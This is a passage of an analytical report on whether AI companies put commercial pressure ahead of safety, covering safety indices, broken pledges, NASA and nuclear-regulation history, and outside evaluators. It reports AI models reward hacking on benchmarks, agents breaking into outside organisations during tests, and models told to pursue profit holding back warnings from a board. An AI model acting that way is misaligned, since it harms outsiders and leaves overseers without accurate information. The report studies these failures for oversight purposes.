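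Both companies withdrew promises when keeping them could have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic stood by one refusal, which threatened its sales and its relations with the government but did not stop it from training better models. Five promises are too few to establish a pattern, and the table leaves out many smaller promises that both companies may have kept.

Nobody who could object was both independent of the company and able to stop it. Anthropic's trustees come closest, since they have no shares to protect and choose most of the directors, but nobody has yet seen them oppose the founders. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them just over half the votes at Alphabet, so other shareholders can't overrule them.

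Employees had some success at Google in 2018, when thousands protested and the company needed their skills. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and nine months after the letter it dropped the weapons pledge.

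## What does evidence across AI companies show about safety and commercial pressure?

The histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include broken promises, but three companies may not be typical, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Comparing more companies helps with both problems. Some comparisons measure resources, meaning the money, staff and computing power that a company gives to safety. Others measure process, such as the tests it runs and the reports it publishes, or outcomes, meaning how its models behave and whom they harm. Good results on one kind of measure don't guarantee good results on another, because a company can put substantial resources into procedures that prevent nothing, and a careless company can avoid causing harm for years by luck.

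### Safety work that also sells products

Much safety work also makes the product better. Businesses won't keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes their files, so even a company that cared only about revenue would train its models to follow instructions. Heavy spending on safety therefore doesn't show whether a company puts safety or profit first. Only decisions in which the two conflict can reveal that, such as whether to spend another month testing a finished model while a rival launches its own.

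*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains which risks markets tend to neglect. A faulty product harms customers, who can stop buying it, but a catastrophe may mostly harm people who never bought anything. A company also can't pay for more damage than its assets cover. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the shareholders' is only $1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would therefore cost the shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would save society $10 billion a year on average.

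Trout also argues that companies do too little safety research, partly because rivals share the benefits. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he suggests making some insurance compulsory, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But the arithmetic above doesn't depend on that proposal.

Anthropic's prospectus describes one conflict between safety and commercial pressure. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even though demand for Claude was growing. This is stronger evidence if the delay was long, since three months would cost the company far more than a week. The account is also Anthropic's own, in a document meant to sell its shares.

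### How much companies spend on safety

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The estimate doesn't separate out safety research.

Even a published figure could mislead, because the amount a company spends on safety can rise while the share falls. Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion a year later. If safety research took 10% of the first figure and 5% of the second (both percentages are invented), spending on it would have risen from $120 million to about $297 million. The company could then truthfully say that it had more than doubled its safety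 budget, without mentioning that safety's share had halved.

How Anthropic allocates computing power would be especially revealing, because it is shorter of computing than of money. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion in hand, but according to its prospectus, customers want more computing than it can supply. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, moving $100 million of computing from customers to safety research would cost it roughly $680 million in sales. It could take the computing from training instead, but would then lose ground to its rivals.

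Former employees also provide some evidence, but it is patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that of about 30 people there who had been working on the risks of AGI, only about 16 remained. This is one person's count, and people who move to another team may continue the same work.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024, by counting research papers, that about 2% of AI research concerned safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, and the same method would work badly for a single company. If a company keeps its capability research secret to protect its lead, safety will make up a larger share of its published papers even if its researchers' work hasn't changed.

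### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparison of companies' procedures. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

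| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
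| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Every company did badly on it, including the two whose founders cited that danger as a reason for building AI.

The simplest charge against AI companies is that commercial success alone pushes safety aside. The ranking doesn't support this, since Anthropic and OpenAI aren't near the bottom. But successful companies can also afford more safety staff and longer reports, which may hide any harm that commercial pressure does. Money alone is evidently not enough for a good grade, since xAI has raised a great deal and still received an F.

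The index also rewards openness. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering it was one of the indicators. A low grade can therefore mean that a company takes few precautions or that it says little about them. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. This is only one of 37 indicators, so it won't change a grade much, but companies can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's campaign.

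eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. OpenAI led the risk assessment category, partly because it ran a wider range of tests. A few days after the index came out, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face. The panel had given the company credit for how much it tested, but the accident came from how it ran a test. To its credit, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it put them into wide internal use.

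### Whether companies keep their promises

The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

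Four companies have loosened similar promises. This looks like the effect of competition, especially because some of them made their new conditions depend on what rivals do. They may also have found, as Anthropic said it had, that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The changed policies alone don't establish that, because a company that reserves the right to continue while its rivals do has weakened its promise but hasn't announced that it will release a model it knows to be dangerous.

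Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments the companies had begun making in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

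A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company might guard its weights well but not say so, because describing the defences could help a thief. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that has done nothing, so the promise is of little use to them.

Companies' average score on one measure of openness also fell in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their data, computing and models' effects. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed its questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean all the original companies became more secretive.

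In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for admissions of risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people didn't intend. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the danger of racing to build or deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts had rated it among the most severe risks.

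A company might avoid that subject because it is embarrassing, or because nobody can sue a company merely for racing. Discrimination is already illegal in many countries, so lawyers have a reason to insist on mentioning it. The sample also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers chose the companies. Anthropic has since been much franker about misalignment. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first of the 88 risks listed is that the company's models have acted in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

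### Time for testing

Testing time is a better guide to priorities than most of these measures, because testing a finished model for another month delays its release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model. Two years earlier, testers of GPT-4 had six months. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

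Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and that automated tests had since made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, because a program can run through thousands of questions overnight, which would take people weeks. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. Automated tests won't necessarily shorten that work if people need the time to think of what to try.

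A comparison of companies would need to record how many days before release testers received the final model, and whether they could still stop the release. An evaluator who has three weeks and can delay a launch may do more good than one who has three months but can only write a report.

### Comparing how models behave

Developers run most of the published tests of their own models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests many companies' models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results for two kinds of failure.

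Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, much as the contractors in Texarkana did by teaching the answers to the final test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia.

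Differences this large suggest that developers can reduce both problems a good deal with existing methods. They are weaker evidence of companies' priorities, because customers dislike both problems. A business that pays for working software doesn't want a program that merely passes its tests, so a company that cared only about sales would also work hard to reduce reward hacking.

Google's results also depend heavily on the model and the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a cheaper line than Argon, so its high rate of reward hacking may reflect Google's smaller models more than the company's overall standards. Gray Swan may also have a conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt releases, and an OpenAI model came first on reward hacking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Other researchers could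 check the findings by repeating the tests.

### Break-ins during tests

Some failures have already harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Then, in August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a similar incident at Meta. Within a few months, three competitors had lost control of models in the same way.

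Competition is one possible cause. Companies in a hurry may connect tests to the internet because this is quicker than building a realistic imitation, or restart a test before they understand a warning. If competition was the main cause, incidents should cluster before release dates, and staff should cite deadlines in their messages as a reason for skipping precautions.

The same pattern could arise without any race if several companies had bought test environments from one contractor. A single mistake could then have affected all of them, and three incidents would be little more evidence of a race than one. The public accounts differ somewhat, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment while Anthropic described tests that people had configured badly. That makes a single fault less likely, but one contractor could have made both mistakes. The companies could settle this by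 naming who built and ran each test.

The incidents may also reflect the unsolved technical problem of making capable agents respect limits while they pursue a goal. If so, even a careful company with no rivals would have had incidents, and more capable models should cause more of them unless control methods also improve. Anthropic's first risk factor, that models may take harmful actions nobody directed, supports this explanation.

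But a company can contain a model that it can't fully control. Biologists use sealed laboratories to work with germs that cause incurable diseases. Similarly, a company can run hacking tests on machines with no internet connection, although these tests are less realistic and cost more to build. So the technical problem may explain why the agents attacked, but haste or carelessness explains why they could reach anyone outside.

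The number of incidents can't show which company is safest. A company that runs more tests and searches its records more thoroughly will find more break-ins. A fair comparison would require data on how many tests each company ran and checked, and what it did at the first sign of trouble.

### Instructing AI systems to pursue profit

Companies increasingly use AI to sort internal reports, so telling the AI to pursue profit could affect which warnings reach the people in charge. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So tested this by putting eight AI models in the role of a finance assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing a possible warning and decided whether to recommend telling the board.

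In all three documents, a company expert gave a reassuring explanation. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below five, the number at which the board had to be told. In another, most near-accidents happened on the night shift, and a manager attributed this to the shift's good habit of reporting them. The third was about whether a chemical needed a stronger warning label.

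Some runs had no further instruction. Others told the assistant that its primary objective was to maximise profitability and warned it against both needless alarms and missed risks. A third version also listed the costs of both mistakes. Each combination was run 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total.

| Result | No profit instruction | Profit instruction | Profit instruction with costs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
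| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Noted the risk, then dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Change in share accepting the reassurance | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

So the board would hear about 605 of every 1,000 such reports instead of 744. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, but they also tended to rate the same facts as less severe when told to pursue profit.

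Models varied widely around this average. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance about 21 percentage points more often with the profit instruction than without it, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. The developers' training methods evidently matter, although the experiment doesn't show which ones helped.

A second experiment with four models compared different wordings. An instruction to maximise growth or efficiency raised acceptance of the reassurance by 9.7 points, slightly more than the profit instruction did. An instruction to pursue both profit and safety still raised it by 6.4 points, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. If the result holds, adding "and safety" to a business objective may do little to protect safety.

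An instruction to pursue safety alone made almost no difference. According to So, this shows that the models weren't simply obeying orders, because if they were, the safety instruction should have had an equally strong effect in the other direction. But the models may already have been treating safety as part of the job, in which case repeating it would change little. In the main experiment, they recommended telling the board in about three-quarters of cases without any instruction.

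The study has other limits:

- The cases were borderline, so accepting the reassurance was not clearly wrong. A model that didn't report four accidents was following the company's own threshold. When the danger was obvious, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions.
- Eight models are a small sample. The main result was statistically significant in four of the five analyses but narrowly missed in the fifth, which allowed for differences between models in the strictest way.
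- Other AI models scored the answers. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed with the AI scores about as often as they agreed with each other.
- Several of the models were small or already old by late 2026. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut the effect from about 20 points to 3.

The experiment shows that ordinary business language can shift an AI system's judgement in doubtful cases, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real companies. This matters because people already filter warnings this way. In 1986 nobody told the officials who launched Challenger that engineers had objected, and an AI filter could repeat one such omission across thousands of reports. A company could check its own system by running the same reports with and without the profit instruction and comparing what reaches the board. Repeating the main experiment costs about $123.

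## Which safeguards keep a purpose from being overridden?

Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch but had no power to stop it. OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but found that they could lose almost the whole staff as a result. A safeguard's value therefore depends on who can use it and what they would lose by doing so. An institution can also carry out a safeguard faithfully without changing any decision, like the university whose staff all pass a safety course that prevents no accidents.

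### Separating promoters from regulators

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the money for safety research and preferred to spend it on a new type of reactor. At the Commission's 1972 hearings on emergency cooling, some of its own researchers testified that they doubted its rules were adequate.

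Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Safety officials no longer answered to anyone whose success depended on building reactors.

The NRC soon showed that it would impose large costs. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. But two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited its regulatory staff from the agency Congress abolished.

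The companies an agency regulates can also pressure it. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to close by the end of the year, but they let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner financial losses.

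Congress can also change its mind. In 2024 it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The change may be sensible, because excessive caution about reactors can keep dirtier power stations open, but it again gives the regulator part of the promoter's job.

Most of the people who decide whether a frontier AI model is safe enough to release still work for the company that will sell it.

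### Independent money for safety engineers

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but its safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that this had defeated the office's purpose. An engineer who wanted more tests had to ask for funds from managers who were trying to meet a schedule.

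The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver. Under that arrangement, a manager in Lawrence Mulloy's position probably could not have waived a launch constraint six times in a row on his own.

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre with its own budget in 2003 and gave its chief engineer authority over technical standards. Within a few years it had spread much of that authority among its field centres, so it never quite built the separate body the Board had described.

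The new arrangements faced a serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. The crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, so the two men did not appeal, and the shuttle flew safely.

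In this case NASA again put the schedule ahead of its safety staff's advice. But nobody had told the officials who launched Challenger in 1986 that engineers objected, whereas Griffin heard the objections directly and took responsibility for rejecting them. The dissenters also kept their jobs. NASA had accepted long delays too, and Node 2, the space station module whose launch date had worried managers before Columbia, flew more than three and a half years late.

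The shuttle later flew 22 more times without a loss, but that proves little. Even at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of such a run was about two in three.

### Restoring outside checks on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, those employees depended on the company for their pay and promotion while checking its work.

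Congress addressed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve each individual employee who acts for it and makes it illegal for their supervisors to interfere. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like Boeing's MCAS that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

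An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder by reorganising the employees who act for the FAA. The panel also found that managers could still use pay and layoff rankings to retaliate against those employees for using the additional authority the law had given them.

A month before the panel reported, the plug covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Although nobody had died, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025, which cost Boeing a lot of money. The 2020 law had focused on design approval, but this failure happened in the factory.

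Congress has also loosened one of the Act's requirements. The Act barred the certification of new aircraft without a modern cockpit alert system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots who move between versions of the MAX benefit from similar cockpits, but Congress still waived the deadline when enforcing it would have cost Boeing sales.

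### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, doesn't specify how directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh profit, the people the company affects and its stated purpose against one another. The law generally protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.

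Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not use this provision unless they also held enough shares. The minimum is 2% of the shares or, for a company listed on a stock exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company would cost tens of billions of dollars. Listing therefore made the minimum much easier to meet. But the shareholder would have to risk legal costs, any proceeds would normally go to the company, and most people with $2 million of shares would rather the company earned more.

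Delaware has had public benefit corporations since 2013, but no court there appears to have held directors liable for balancing competing interests badly. According to WPXI's report on Anthropic's listing, few such companies have traded on the stock market, and all were much smaller than Anthropic. The law also requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. A company can write this report itself, against standards it chose, so the report can easily become a formality.

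Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of the public benefit corporation "ethics-washing", citing Elon Musk's xAI as an example. But CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had quietly given up that status the year before. This supports the essay's complaint in a different way, because it shows that a company can abandon the form when it no longer suits the owners. In Delaware, a simple majority of shareholders' votes is enough to do so unless the charter sets a different threshold.

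The benefit corporation form still has some value, because it lets directors do things they might otherwise have to defend in court. If the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, they generally have to seek the best price, while a benefit corporation's directors can take a lower offer from a more careful buyer. The law protects directors who already want to put the mission first, but does little to make other directors do so.

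### Do special structures withstand financial pressure?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asks whether corporate form affects what AI companies do. She compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI, which has changed its form several times, and Anthropic, which combines a benefit corporation with a trust. She concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

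Her explanation starts with the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. She doubts that this pressure leaves any of the three with the right incentives to put humanity's benefit first when doing so would hurt its business.

The comparison is useful because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have different structures, yet all three have weakened pledges to pause. But "any tensions" is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at real commercial risk, and the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation had formally delayed two models by May 2026. The comparison also can't show what these companies would have done without their unusual structures, since all three compete for the same customers and staff. It is safer to conclude only that corporate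 structure hasn't been enough to preserve costly promises about the race itself.

Lévesque also considers ways to enforce a company's mission. State attorneys general have used the strongest one so far by setting conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, which they could do because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so attorneys general have no equivalent power over its mission, though they could still sue if it broke other laws.

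The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have described how shareholders can abandon a mission that most of them support. Suppose shares in a careful company are worth $100 each, and a bidder who would run it carelessly offers $103. A small shareholder who would give up $3 a share to keep the company careful knows that his few shares won't decide the outcome, so he sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. Anthropic's founders can block such a bid because they control just over half the votes on general matters.

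*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether AI companies addressed the right problem when they weakened their shareholders' power. The pressure that brought Altman back in 2023 came largely from OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, and voting rules don't restrain people who can leave.

A board that guards a mission can also do harm by acting. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* summarises a paper about Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000, letting independent directors protect its social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the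 opposite of what they wanted.

According to the paper, guardians who answer to nobody may be "worse than useless". The Ben & Jerry's case supports this only partly. The summary links the dispute to billions in lost market value, but Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after an unpopular attempt to buy a consumer health business. The directors failed because Unilever could get around them, and a board with firmer control over the licence might have succeeded, whatever one thinks of its aim.

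### Outsiders inside AI companies

Directors and regulators can act only on what they know, and AI companies keep most of the relevant facts private. Placing evaluators inside a company is an attempt to solve that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company. Anthropic has started giving METR staff access much like an employee's.

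OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part, which is to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) give many of the terms:

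| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence, but not the conclusions |
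| Right to disclose limits | METR can publicly challenge redactions | Apollo can explain the conditions of its work |

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has authorised. This is a serious restriction, because the most useful person to interview may be someone whose manager would rather not authorise it. However, OpenAI did agree not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

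Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

OpenAI's other three evaluators have different tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. That study could be the most informative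 because it would help show whether the tests affect decisions.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before getting employee-like access. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

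Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks on a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. They interviewed employees and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

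METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and thought AI itself probably explained much of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure is hard to reconcile with a rate of progress that only doubled. People judge their own productivity poorly, and the tasks AI speeds up may not be the ones holding research back. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though it had changed its mind about some bottlenecks during the study.

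In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

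METR published these criticisms two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is good evidence that the company could not dictate METR's conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than the company's lead.

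The terms of review have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. Under the new programme, METR can publish its findings without permission.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, so Anthropic can't cut its income. But Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR also uses free computing credits from the companies it studies. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a large business helping companies use Claude, so it has more to lose commercially from a harsh report than METR does.

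None of these evaluators can stop a release. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that effective overseers need secure funding, control over their own membership, and the power to make some decisions that bind the company. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which has these features and reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Yet when Meta announced major changes to its content rules in January 2025, the board complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure. This suggests that a board can have binding power over individual cases but little influence on a company's most important decisions.

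### Voluntary promises and compulsory audits

The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord itself. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its evaluators. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI cited the accord because the accord demands less than Altman had promised. A weak common standard can give companies an excuse to abandon their own stronger promises.

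Illinois now legally requires audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether audits improve safety depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

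In a randomly chosen group of factories, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit, and those factories then cut their pollution. The usual audits had been a formality, and changing who employed the auditors made the audits useful. AI audits are harder to recheck, because researchers agree much less on how to measure a model's danger than on how to measure smoke. But a state could still assign auditors or pay them from a common fund.

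### Protecting people who speak up

Employees often learn about a danger years before an auditor does, but they can lose a lot by reporting it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares.

Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the Challenger launch, told the Presidential Commission about the engineers' objections. The company demoted him. Members of Congress then threatened Thiokol's NASA contracts, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. He recovered his career because powerful people took his side in public, which most people who report a problem can't count on.

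California law has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. The law's main provisions cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem gets less protection, although California's general whistleblower law may help if the company has broken a law.

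Paying people to report wrongdoing can work too. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care may also differ in other ways that affect reporting. A reckless test of an AI model may leave no money to recover, but a government could pay rewards from fines for breaking safety rules.

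An anonymous hotline can also become a formality. If nobody calls it, the company may have no problems, or its staff may expect managers to ignore their reports. A company could distinguish between these cases by publishing how many reports it received and what it changed as a result.

### Liability and insurance

If the law makes a company liable for an accident, victims can sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But they can sue only after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. Insurance can cover damages beyond the company's assets and make the company pay for risk in advance.

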